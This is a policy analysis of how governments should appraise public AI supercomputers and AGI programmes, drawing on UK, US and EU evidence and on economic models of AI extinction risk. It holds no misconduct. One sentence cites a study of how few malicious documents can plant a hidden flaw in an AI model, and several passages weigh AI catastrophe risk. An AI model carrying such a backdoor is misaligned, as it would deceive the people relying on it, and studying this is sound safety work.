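A government that builds can reduce the risk of obsolescence by buying in stages. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) seeks a site for a £750 million supercomputer that would open in two phases, in early 2028 and in the 2029–30 financial year. The department would spend £150 million on new kinds of chips, £250 million on more specialised hardware in a later purchase, and £350 million on established chips, the data centre and its infrastructure. It can therefore choose some of the hardware after seeing how the first machines perform. But the £750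 million covers only construction. Running costs make up 42% of the total in the invented example, so an appraisal based only on the construction budget would leave out a large part of the cost.

Vouchers have most of the advantages of renting and let researchers choose the supplier. Officials would also learn from unspent vouchers that they had overestimated demand. However, a university buying a few hours may pay more per hour than a government buying millions. When chips are scarce, vouchers may also raise prices more than they increase research.

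### What is an hour of computing worth?

The rental price is the easiest way to value a chip-hour, but it measures only what a buyer would pay for a private purpose. It leaves out the benefit to patients who are helped by published research but never rent chips. It can also be too high when a few suppliers dominate the market, or too low when investors subsidise cloud companies to win customers. In the example with falling prices, benefits not captured by the rental price would have to add £251 million for the cluster to break even.

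The AI Research Resource is free to its users, so a long queue shows only that people want more computing time at a price of zero. Teams that value an hour at 10p and teams that value it at £10 both apply. Surveys that ask users what they would pay can also mislead, because researchers who exaggerate may get a bigger machine. Offering each team a choice between computing time and cash for other research costs would reveal more. A team that chooses £1 over a chip-hour values the hour at less than £1.

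Massimo Florio, an economist at the University of Milan, and his colleagues developed a fuller method for research facilities and applied it to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. They add up the gains to each group a facility affects: students who earn more after training there, suppliers who learn by filling difficult orders, scientists who use the results, visitors, and taxpayers who would pay something for discoveries they never use. They count the value of unforeseeable discoveries as zero because nobody can estimate it.

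Suppose the invented cluster trains 200 students a year and each earns £3,000 a year more for 30 years. Five years of training would add about £50 million to the benefits, a fifth of the shortfall. This estimate assumes that the cluster caused the higher pay, but students who win time on a supercomputer may be unusually able and would probably have earned more anyway.

Scientific papers are even harder to value. Florio's method values a paper largely by the cost of producing it, which is mostly scientists' time. A mistaken paper therefore counts as much as an equally expensive breakthrough. AI makes this problem worse, because a tool that halved the time needed to write a paper would appear to halve the paper's value.

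Analysts can also take a rate of return from studies of past public research, such as Fieldhouse and Mertens's, and apply it to the new spending. Those studies mostly cover whole research programmes, in which people were the main expense, so their results may not hold for extra chips. They also report average returns, and the hundredth million pounds of computing may achieve much less than the first if researchers lack data or skilled staff. These returns already include the value of trained people and new knowledge, so adding them to Florio's benefits would count some benefits twice.

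Supporters of large projects often quote multipliers from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. If every £1 of sales leads a firm to buy 40p of supplies at home, and its suppliers do the same, total sales come to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or £1.67. A £250 million cluster would then have an "economic impact" of £417 million. But if £180 million of the budget goes on imported chips, only £70 million is spent at home, and the impact falls to about £117 million.

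More fundamentally, any construction project would keep builders and suppliers busy, so these effects are not benefits of computing. Many of those builders and suppliers would also have had other work. HM Treasury tells analysts to ignore the related effect of workers spending their wages, because almost any public spending produces it. It also tells them not to use changes in GDP to compare options. DSIT's annex quotes an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add up to 1.5% to annual productivity growth, but no appraiser could attribute a share of that growth to a single cluster.

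Option value is the benefit of being able to do something later, even if the need never arises. A national cluster might keep hospitals and laboratories working if a foreign government cut off their access to AI, as the American order against Anthropic did in June 2026. Suppose such a cut would cost the country £500 million and the cluster would prevent the whole loss. The chance of a cut would have to be about 11% a year for this benefit to cover the missing £251 million. Nobody knows the true probability, but ministers can discuss whether 11% is believable. They should also ask whether 5,000 chips could replace what was lost, and whether the country would have a model to run on them.

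Renting also has option value, because a government that has not bought this year's chips can switch to next year's. An appraisal that counts the security of owning a machine but omits this flexibility will be biased towards building.

The results of all these methods also depend on whose gains count. HM Treasury normally includes only gains to people who live in the United Kingdom. If a British team publishes a medical discovery, the total leaves out the benefits to patients abroad, which makes open research look less valuable than it is to the world. The total also leaves out the profits of a start-up that uses free British computing and then moves its business to California, which is a good reason to ask what companies will do in Britain in return for free computing time.

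### When another method is better

Cost-benefit analysis adds little when officials cannot put a believable price on the main benefit. HM Treasury gives national security as an example and recommends cost-effectiveness analysis instead, in which the government decides how much of something it needs and analysts find the cheapest way to get it.

Suppose the intelligence agencies need the 35 million chip-hours a year in the invented example. Over five years the cluster supplies 175 million chip-hours at a discounted cost of £431 million, or £2.46 each. After discounting, renting costs £1.81 per chip-hour if the price stays at £2, and £1.03 if it falls by 30% a year. But an ordinary cloud service may not be secure enough. Building is cheaper if the extra security would add more than 36% to a steady rental price, or more than 140% to a falling one. Officials can check this by getting quotes from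 suppliers, which is much easier than putting a price on national security. They cannot use cost-effectiveness analysis to establish whether the agencies need 35 million chip-hours a year.

Multi-criteria decision analysis helps compare options whose differences can't all be measured in the same unit. In choosing a site for its £750 million supercomputer, DSIT is considering the host's experience, value for money, wider benefits such as training specialists, and whether power and space will be ready in time. HM Treasury accepts this kind of analysis for narrowing a long list of options if an expert runs it, but advises against the simpler practice of weighting criteria and scoring options.

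The simple version goes wrong because the weights don't reflect how much the options differ. For example, one site might cost £10 million less than another but get power four years later. If cost and readiness have equal weight, and the better site on each scores 10 and the worse one 0, the sites tie. In the approved method, called swing weighting, experts judge which difference matters more, £10 million or four years. Because chips lose 30% of their value each year, few would choose to save the £10 million.

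## What have evaluations of public compute found?

Published evaluations of public computers seldom follow the methods HM Treasury recommends. Auditors have checked how officials planned and bought the machines, operators have counted users and projects, and a few researchers have calculated a financial return. Almost nobody has compared scientists who got computing time with similar scientists who did not, so there is much more evidence about how busy the machines are than about what would have happened without them.

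### The British audit

The broadest recent review is the National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026). The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, looked at how DSIT and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, choose, build and maintain research facilities. It held 27 interviews with officials, visited six facilities and had specialists read six business cases. The facilities included ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, but not the AI Research Resource. The auditors chose them to cover different kinds, so the findings may not be typical of all publicly funded research.

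The evaluations found that officials spent a lot of time on cost-benefit analysis but made little use of it. UKRI chose projects mainly on scientific merit because the benefits of any one facility are so hard to predict. That is sensible for a facility that does something new, but harder to justify for a supercomputer, which usually replaces an older one and whose output has a market price. The business cases also did not make clear how uncertain the benefits were. DSIT has since limited the main part of a business case to 12 pages and asked for clearer information about risk.

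The auditors also found serious over-optimism. A 2021 business case described the upgrade of a research aircraft as "very low risk" before anyone had done detailed feasibility studies. UKRI had spent £46 million of the £49 million budget when it decided in February 2026 to retire the plane. Teams on 14 of 24 current projects reported no major threat to their goals, but these were self-assessments.

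On computing, the main criticism was delay. ARCHER2 opened in November 2021, 18 months late, as the 22nd fastest computer in the world. It would have ranked 13th if it had opened on time, and has since fallen to 88th. Reviews in 2021 and 2023 recommended that the government plan for its replacement, but ministers cancelled one proposal in 2024 and published a plan only in July 2025. ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026, at least 13 months before its successor starts. The successor will cost up to £750 million to build and run for five years, about ten times as much as ARCHER2. That is up to £12.5 million for each month of operation, so another 18-month delay with the hardware already in place would be very expensive. DSIT's plan for an AI supercomputer at the same price is a separate project.

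The auditors concluded that UKRI's projects had contributed significantly to science. They based this on examples, such as simulations on ARCHER2 that could help wind farms produce more power. They did not estimate how much of this work would have gone ahead on other machines, so the audit provides much better evidence about how officials managed the projects than about what the country gained.

Better monitoring would help, but UKRI does not tell facilities which results to measure and has no central record of how they perform. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, tells MPs that UKRI measures publications, citations, jobs and new companies, but "not [...] in a completely consistent way". Even with consistent figures, it would be unclear how much of this would have happened without the facilities. It is also unclear who will follow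 up the audit. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026), a new government had dissolved DSIT by August, and MPs were still asking what that meant in practice.

### Isambard-AI and Dawn

The AI Research Resource offers time on two main machines, Dawn and Isambard-AI. Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*. Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in July 2025, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. That is about £41,000 a chip, including the building and equipment, compared with £50,000 in the previous section's invented example. If each chip costs as much to run and is used as much as in that example, an hour on one of Isambard-AI's chips must be worth about £2.40 to society for the machine to break even.

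Researchers and companies apply for computing time through several routes. One route for early-stage AI products offered 2 million free chip-hours in blocks of 50,000 to 150,000, enough for 13 to 40 projects. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offered each scientific project between 200,000 and 1 million hours, and a more general call had up to 8 million hours available on Isambard-AI. In July 2026 the government added a call for cloud computing access, according to the change log for its *AI Research Resource* (2026) page.

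The fullest account of the results so far comes from the University of Bristol, which operates Isambard. *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in the first year. In every call, applicants requested more computing time than was available. The report describes ten projects, including a blood test for Alzheimer's disease and cameras that spot sick cows. The university chose these successes, and the report gives no information about projects that failed or applicants who were turned away.

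Some of the figures also need checking. The university says that the company Prima Mente, which it says was allocated 1 million chip-hours, trained a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 80 trillion tokens (small pieces of data). That training would take about 33 million chip-hours, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token and chips running at 40% of their normal top speed. The figures could be consistent if the model uses only a few of its parameters at a time, but the university does not say that it does. An auditor could check the figures against the computer's usage records.

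The average project is small. Running all of Isambard's chips continuously for a year would supply 48 million chip-hours, or an average of at most 48,000 for each of the 1,000 projects. Meta used about 31 million hours on similar chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so a full year of Isambard would be enough for about one and a half such models. The first year's results are evidence about sharing a machine among many modest projects, but provide little evidence about what a public developer could achieve by using all of it for one.

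### The American pilot

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it, matches researchers with computers, data and software that federal agencies and companies contribute. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with users in every state. NSF says the pilot had supported over 800 projects by September 2026.

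NSF calls some of these outcomes "measurable", but they are mostly counts and descriptions of projects. It also says that much of the work "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue", but reports no test of this claim. In one project, Cornell researchers built a virtual world in which AI systems tie and untie knots, and found that the systems did worse as the knots became more complex. The team might have obtained this result with a smaller grant of computing time from the university or a company.

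A reliable benefit-cost ratio for the pilot requires knowing what it cost. AIP reported that the pilot ran on existing agency budgets and gifts in kind, such as Amazon's offer of cloud credits for at least 20 projects. Like the companies' gifts to the Genesis Mission, these credits are hard to put a dollar value on.

The permanent version is far smaller than its planners wanted. An official task force recommended spending $2.6 billion. In September 2025 Congress had still not authorised a full-scale programme, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. NSF has since awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to coordinate the resource, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which will run the centre. The award pays for organisation and user support, so it will not by itself buy the computing power the task force wanted.

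### EuroHPC and the gigafactories

EuroHPC, a partnership between the European Union, most of its member states and several other countries, has bought shared supercomputers since 2018. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, cost about €500 million and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with staff who help companies use it. Start-ups can get up to 5,000 chip-hours through the simplest route, up to 50,000 through the next and more through a third.

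The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025. By June, the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest. These show that companies and governments would like to host a subsidised data centre, but not that enough customers would pay to use one. Five gigafactories would have about half a million chips, or about 2% of the 27 million H100-equivalents that Berg and Ho expected American companies to buy by the end of 2027. The share would be somewhat higher if the gigafactories used chips newer than the H100.

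The European Court of Auditors reviewed the EU's wider AI policy in 2024, before the AI factories existed. It found that the Commission had increased its spending on AI without drawing in more private money, and had not properly monitored what the projects achieved. It also found that the gap between American and European investment in AI had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. This does not show what effect EU funding had, because the gap might have grown faster without it. The auditors' yearly reports on EuroHPC mainly cover its accounts and whether it followed the rules.

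### Returns on older supercomputers

Two older services have estimated ratios of benefits to costs, which the newer ones lack. ARCHER, the predecessor of ARCHER2, served British scientists from 2013 to 2021. An evaluation for the research council that funded it covered all of the council's supercomputing and estimated benefits of between £3 billion and £9.1 billion for a cost of £466 million, a return of between 6 and 20 times the cost. The upper estimate is three times the lower one, which is a reason for caution.

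XSEDE coordinated American research supercomputers and supported their users from 2011 to 2022. Craig Stewart and colleagues, several of whom had worked on XSEDE, published a study of its returns in 2023. They estimated what similar services would have cost on the open market and divided the total by XSEDE's budget of a little over $20 million a year, which did not include buying the supercomputers. A cautious estimate of the return was 1.87, and their preferred estimate was 3.24.

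The British evaluation's ratios use estimates of the research's value to the economy, while the XSEDE study's ratios use estimates of what the same help would have cost elsewhere. That cost is easier to estimate, but it equals the benefit only if researchers would have been willing to pay the market price. The table shows how each ratio changes if users would have achieved half of the benefits anyway. It doesn't account for what the alternatives would have cost them.

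| Estimate | Published ratio | If half the benefits would have happened anyway | Share of benefits that must be additional to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| British supercomputing, low | 6.4 | 3.2 | 16% |
| British supercomputing, high | 19.5 | 9.8 | 5% |
| XSEDE, cautious | 1.87 | 0.94 | 53% |
| XSEDE, preferred | 3.24 | 1.62 | 31% |

The British figures may also give computing too much credit. A discovery made on a supercomputer depends on scientists, laboratories and data as well, and these usually cost far more than the computing. If computing made up a tenth of the cost of the research and received a tenth of the credit, the ratio would fall to between 0.6 and 2. Giving the computer all the credit is reasonable only if the research would have been impossible without it. Users are best placed to judge that, but they have an interest in getting a new machine.

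### Would the research have happened anyway?

The University of Bristol writes that Isambard-AI let each of its ten teams do work they could not have done anywhere else, but this cannot be true of all ten. A team in Manchester built its air pollution model with eight chips in two days, or 384 chip-hours, which it could have rented for about £770 at the previous section's assumed price of £2 per chip-hour. Another project, on how few malicious documents it takes to plant a hidden flaw in an AI model, had Anthropic as a partner, and Anthropic has far more chips than Isambard-AI.

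Other cases are more convincing. A team at University College London has used more than half a million hours of computing time to build models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. Renting that time would cost over £1 million, more than many university grants could cover, and companies have little commercial reason to build such models. Medical teams also needed somewhere secure to process patients' records, although a commercial data centre in Britain might have met the same standard.

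Studies with comparison groups suggest that public support can lead to little additional research, even when the research it supports is good. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared American medical researchers who narrowly won a government grant with those who narrowly missed one. The grant raised a researcher's output by only about one paper over the next five years, or 7%, probably because many of those who missed out found other funding. Computing time may be harder to replace than a grant, particularly in large amounts, but rejected applicants may still find ways to continue their research.

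For supercomputers, the closest equivalent is a 2015 study by Amy Apon and colleagues, who compared American universities with and without their own supercomputers. Universities that had them produced research more efficiently in chemistry, physics, civil engineering and evolutionary biology, but the researchers found no such advantage in computer science, economics or English. This is some of the best evidence that computing increases research in certain fields. However, universities that buy supercomputers may differ in other ways, and the data predate modern AI, which has greatly increased computer scientists' demand for chips.

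The new programmes could produce better evidence cheaply because they reject some applicants. At one early stage, the American pilot had received over 600 requests and approved about 350 projects. Evaluators could follow applicants just above and just below the cutoff for approval for a few years, and compare what they published and built and which chips they used. Choosing between equally scored proposals by lottery would make the comparison fairer still. None of the three public programmes appears to have published such a study.

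### Access outside the large companies

Public computers clearly serve people outside the large AI companies, but they may not widen access very much if those users had other ways to get chips. Universities with strong research records lead seven of the ten projects that the University of Bristol describes, and three of those are at Bristol itself, though the ten are not a representative sample. The presence of users in all 50 American states is better evidence of wider access, although a state can be counted because of one well-equipped university.

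Free computing time also does little for a team that cannot afford engineers. On the route for early-stage products, UKRI gives computing time but no money. A university with its own specialists can apply for 50,000 hours and make good use of them within six months, whereas a small charity with a good idea may not be able to apply. Evaluators could measure this by asking every applicant, including unsuccessful ones, what computing they had before and whether they needed help to use more. The American pilot's training for thousands of students may do more to widen access than extra chips, but NSF does not report how many of those students went on to do AI research.

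Free access is a subsidy to companies. Prima Mente's million hours would cost about £2 million at £2 an hour. *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Public Accounts Committee wants UKRI to take more shares in the businesses it funds. UKRI has been wary of this because it does not want to hold back their growth. Shares might bring taxpayers a return, but a profit would not show that public computing had caused a company's success, because the shares' value would depend on its whole business.

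### Independence from foreign suppliers

National ownership gives a country control over who uses a machine and where the data go. Doctors can train a model on Isambard-AI without sending patients' records abroad, and a foreign cloud company cannot close their account. The evidence for this independence is fairly strong because it follows from where the machine is and who runs it.

Public compute has not made Europe independent in hardware. Isambard-AI and JUPITER use Nvidia chips, Dawn uses Intel's, and Finland's LUMI, another large EuroHPC machine, uses AMD's. All three companies are American. Europe has been slow to build up its own chip industry. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors judged that the EU would almost certainly miss its target of 20% of the world chip market by 2030, and cited a Commission forecast that its share would be 11.7%.

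Britain is trying to use its public computers to create domestic chip suppliers. Emran Mian, then DSIT's most senior official, told the Public Accounts Committee that the expanded AI Research Resource would accept several kinds of chip, so that British firms could win their first large customer. That might eventually reduce dependence on Nvidia, but researchers could get less computing for the money if the new chips were slower or harder to program. An evaluation would therefore need to measure both British chipmakers' sales and completed research projects, since the policy could increase the first while reducing the second.

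Installed chips would keep working if the United States stopped selling new ones, but a supercomputer usually needs replacing after about five years, partly because suppliers stop supporting older systems. Without new chips or a domestic supplier, a country would lose most of its protection against a cutoff within that time.

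## Can these methods judge a programme that aims at AGI?

Analysts can value a public supercomputer at today's prices because it changes the economy around it very little. But a successful AGI programme could change wages, growth and the balance of power between states, which analysts treat as fixed in an ordinary appraisal.

### Why AGI breaks the usual assumptions

HM Treasury leaves GDP out of its comparisons because most proposals are too small to affect it noticeably. Officials also ignore the harm done by raising taxes, because ministers normally set a department's budget before anyone appraises its projects. Neither omission suits a programme that costs 0.8% of GDP a year and is meant to transform the economy.

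Even the discount rate would no longer be fixed. If AGI raised the growth of consumption from 2% to 10% a year, Britain's old rate of 3.5% would become 11.5%, and £1,000 due in ten years would be worth £337 today instead of £709. The rate also includes a fixed allowance for catastrophes, which an AGI programme might itself make more or less likely.

*Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), from the UK Government Actuary's Department, points out that transformational projects are meant to change the conditions on which forecasts depend. HM Treasury found in 2025 that its methods were ineffective at assessing such projects, and a year later it was still promising further guidance.

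### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones puts both growth and human extinction into the calculation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can switch it off whenever they like and keep the living standards they have reached. They should keep it running as long as

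growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

The left side is 10. The right side is about 6 for an average American, because the values that regulators put on a life imply that a year of it is worth about $250,000, and yearly consumption is about $40,000. The left side is larger, so people should start. As they grow richer, each year of life becomes worth more to them relative to further consumption, and they should stop when the right side also reaches 10.

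How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. People should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, even infinite consumption would make an average American's life only a sixth better than it is now. People should then stop after four and a half years, by which time they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. With either value of γ, they should never start if the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%.

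In a second version, everyone faces the risk once, when AI arrives, and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
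|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives make such a difference because an extra year of life, unlike an extra dollar, does not lose value as people get richer. British officials already use this idea in their appraisals, where they discount health benefits at 1.5%, well below the standard rate.

The μ in Britain's discount-rate formula is the same quantity as γ in Jones's models. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets it at 1, the value at which a 35% chance of extinction is acceptable in Jones's model. The same guidance cites research that puts it at 1.3 or 1.5. In Jones's second model, with no gain in life expectancy, those values would lower the acceptable risk to about 15% and 10%. HM Treasury chose its figure for roads and hospitals, where the difference matters much less, so it would be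 reckless to use it for AGI.

Jones writes that the 1% and 2% figures are "completely made up", and he does not claim to have found the right level of risk. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse. It also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause. The post, whose code was corrected in August 2025, reports that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

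For a government, the main limitation is that Jones compares AI with no AI. If private companies would take the same risk anyway, a government can use a cutoff of 5% to judge whether humanity should build AGI, but the cutoff is little help in deciding whether taxpayers should fund it.

### How much should a government spend on safety?

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that advanced AI is coming and asks what it would be worth paying to make it safer. The paper starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person.

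In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. He assumes that half of this risk is removable, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with other values, the best amount was on average 8.1% of GDP a year, about ten times the cost of an Apollo-sized programme. Jones gives no weight to future generations in these calculations.

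But in a third of the simulations the best amount to spend on safety was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, the first dollars spent on safety each return about three dollars in benefits. If safety research were only a fifth as effective, those dollars would return 60 cents each and the government should spend nothing. The 15.8% depends on a guess about how effective safety research is, because nobody has measured it.

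The result does support spending on safety, if the government can find measures that work. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar view by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They avoid arguments based on the far future because those would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which no democratic government could ask for. None of this supports an AGI programme as such. Berg and Ho's project would spend most of its money on hardware, which does not in itself make a model safer.

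### Catastrophes that swamp the calculation

Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it a hundred times less likely. These possible losses add $10 billion, $1 billion, $100 million and so on to the expected loss, so an analyst can safely ignore the most extreme ones. But if each tenfold increase only halves the probability, they add $10 billion, $50 billion, $250 billion and so on, and the total depends almost entirely on where the analyst stops counting. Statisticians say that such a risk has a fat tail.

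Weitzman argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that unprecedented dangers tend to have fat tails, because past experience provides so little evidence of how likely the worst outcomes are. His "dismal theorem" shows that under certain assumptions the expected loss has no limit. To get a usable answer, an analyst has to cap the worst loss by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, and the answer then depends heavily on that value. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers that might be comparable to climate change, though he considers climate change the most worrying.

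Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem has unreasonable implications. If the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion, under Weitzman's assumptions it should pay, even if the probability of a collision had a million zeros after the decimal point. Nordhaus would treat the end of consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Jones's models do this too, by giving death a value of zero, so the only loss from extinction is the rest of people's lives.

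Nordhaus also notes that the theorem contains no policy. It describes how bad the future might be, whereas a government needs to know how much its decision would change that. If a catastrophe is equally likely with and without a state programme, it drops out of the comparison, however terrible it would be. Nordhaus suggests a practical test, using the example of how far to build from an earthquake fault. Planners can work out the safe distance for a once-in-a-century earthquake, then for rarer and rarer ones. They can stop if the distance soon levels off, but if it keeps growing, the decision depends mainly on the most extreme earthquakes. Analysts could do the same with AGI, and if their advice kept changing as they added worse disasters, ministers should not rely on any single figure.

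### A break-even rule

A programme is worth its cost if

(added chance of success × benefit) > cost + (added chance of catastrophe × loss)

Suppose a programme costs $0.5 trillion and raises the chance of getting AGI by five percentage points, compared with what would happen without it. If AGI would bring benefits of $20 trillion, the expected benefit of the programme is $1 trillion and the net gain is $0.5 trillion, with all amounts in today's money. But if the programme also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $500 trillion, an increase of 0.1 percentage points cancels the whole gain.

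| Change to the example | Net gain before any added risk | Added risk that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 trillion | 0.1 points |
| Added chance of success is 10 points | $1.5 trillion | 0.3 points |
| Added chance of success is 2.5 points | Nothing | None is acceptable |
| Cost doubles to $1 trillion | Nothing | None is acceptable |
| Benefit is $100 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 0.9 points |
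| Loss is $3,400 trillion | $0.5 trillion | 0.015 points |

All these numbers are invented, but the losses are not implausibly large. If a life is valued at $10 million, a loss of $500 trillion is equivalent to 50 million deaths, and a loss of $3,400 trillion to the death of roughly every American.

By the same rule, a programme that lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points, perhaps by keeping criminals from getting a dangerous model, would be worth $0.5 trillion even if it did nothing to bring about AGI.

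Nobody can measure a change that small. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The gap between those two answers is 50 times the 0.1-point change that decides the example. The rule can't be used to settle whether supporters or opponents of a programme are right, but it is still useful because both must say how much they think the programme would change the risk, and why.

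### What the rule leaves out

The example assumes that AGI would never exist without the programme. If companies would build it anyway, the programme only makes it arrive sooner. At a 3% discount rate, having $20 trillion of benefits a year sooner is worth $0.6 trillion, barely more than the programme costs. If private spending has doubled, an Apollo-sized budget might bring AGI forward by eight months, which is worth $0.4 trillion, less than the programme costs. Any catastrophe would also come sooner, leaving less time to prevent it.

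The rule also doesn't account for who gains. A benefit of $20 trillion is about $58,000 per American, but the total is the same if a few thousand shareholders receive all of it. Analysts can give more weight to gains for poorer people. With γ at 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the average income as for someone with the average income. But analysts would still have to predict how Congress would tax and share the profits.

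Loss of democratic control is harder to include because any dollar value assigned to it would be arbitrary. If an analyst valued the loss at $100 trillion, a 0.5 percentage point increase in its probability would cancel the gain in the example. Many people would also reject the exercise because they regard free elections as a condition that any programme must meet, and would not trade them for any amount of money.

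Finally, the added chances depend on how other countries respond. If China merged its developers in reply, as Forethought thinks it might, the American programme could cost the same, gain no lead and make an accident or a war more likely. Studies of past research programmes cannot provide an estimate of this effect.

### Deciding without a reliable forecast

Scenario analysis replaces one forecast with several futures. The next table gives invented results, in trillions of dollars, for three choices in three futures.

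| Future | Full programme now | Pilot first | No programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build AGI safely anyway | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Companies run out of money | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| A full programme starts an arms race | −10 | −0.05 | 0 |

Ministers can use scenario analysis to see when each choice goes wrong, but they cannot identify the best choice from it alone because it does not estimate how likely each future is.

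In robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND helped to develop, analysts run a computer model through thousands of futures. They look for a choice that does tolerably well in most of them, and for the conditions that would make it fail. One common test is regret, the gap between a choice's result and the best result available in the same future. In the table, the largest regret is $10 trillion for the full programme, $4 trillion for no programme and $2 trillion for the pilot, so the pilot is the most robust. If the arms race is left out, however, the full programme has the smallest regret. Analysts therefore have to decide whether an arms race is plausible enough to include, but not how likely it is.

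Staged funding lets a government learn more about a programme before committing to it. Suppose the programme in the break-even example is equally likely to add no risk or 0.3 points of risk. It would then either gain $0.5 trillion or lose $1 trillion, an average loss of $0.25 trillion. A $50 billion pilot that revealed which was true would let the government go ahead only if the programme added no risk, for an average gain of $0.2 trillion after paying for the pilot. The pilot would stop being worthwhile if it gave the wrong answer more than about 27% of the time. HM Treasury recommends this kind of analysis for projects that are uncertain or hard to reverse, but warns that the probabilities in it can look more precise than they are.

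Stages help only if the government can stop the programme. At the start, Congress could write into law the conditions for stopping, such as a failed safety test, a theft of the model or a large cost overrun, and have someone outside the project judge whether one had occurred. Officials are supposed to ignore money already spent when they decide whether to continue, but contractors and members of Congress with a data centre in their district will not. Stopping would not recover stolen weights, and a catastrophe could happen between two reviews.

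Choosing how much risk to accept is partly a moral question, and a citizens' assembly can help with that. Organisers select people by lottery to reflect the population, and the members hear experts, debate and vote on recommendations. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AGI could discuss how much danger is worth accepting for the chance of longer lives, or whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. It would also include people on low incomes, who on Jones's reasoning have more to gain from growth and might accept more risk than well-paid officials and AI executives. But its members could not estimate the probability of a catastrophe any better than the experts advising them, and they could not examine classified evidence without government clearance.
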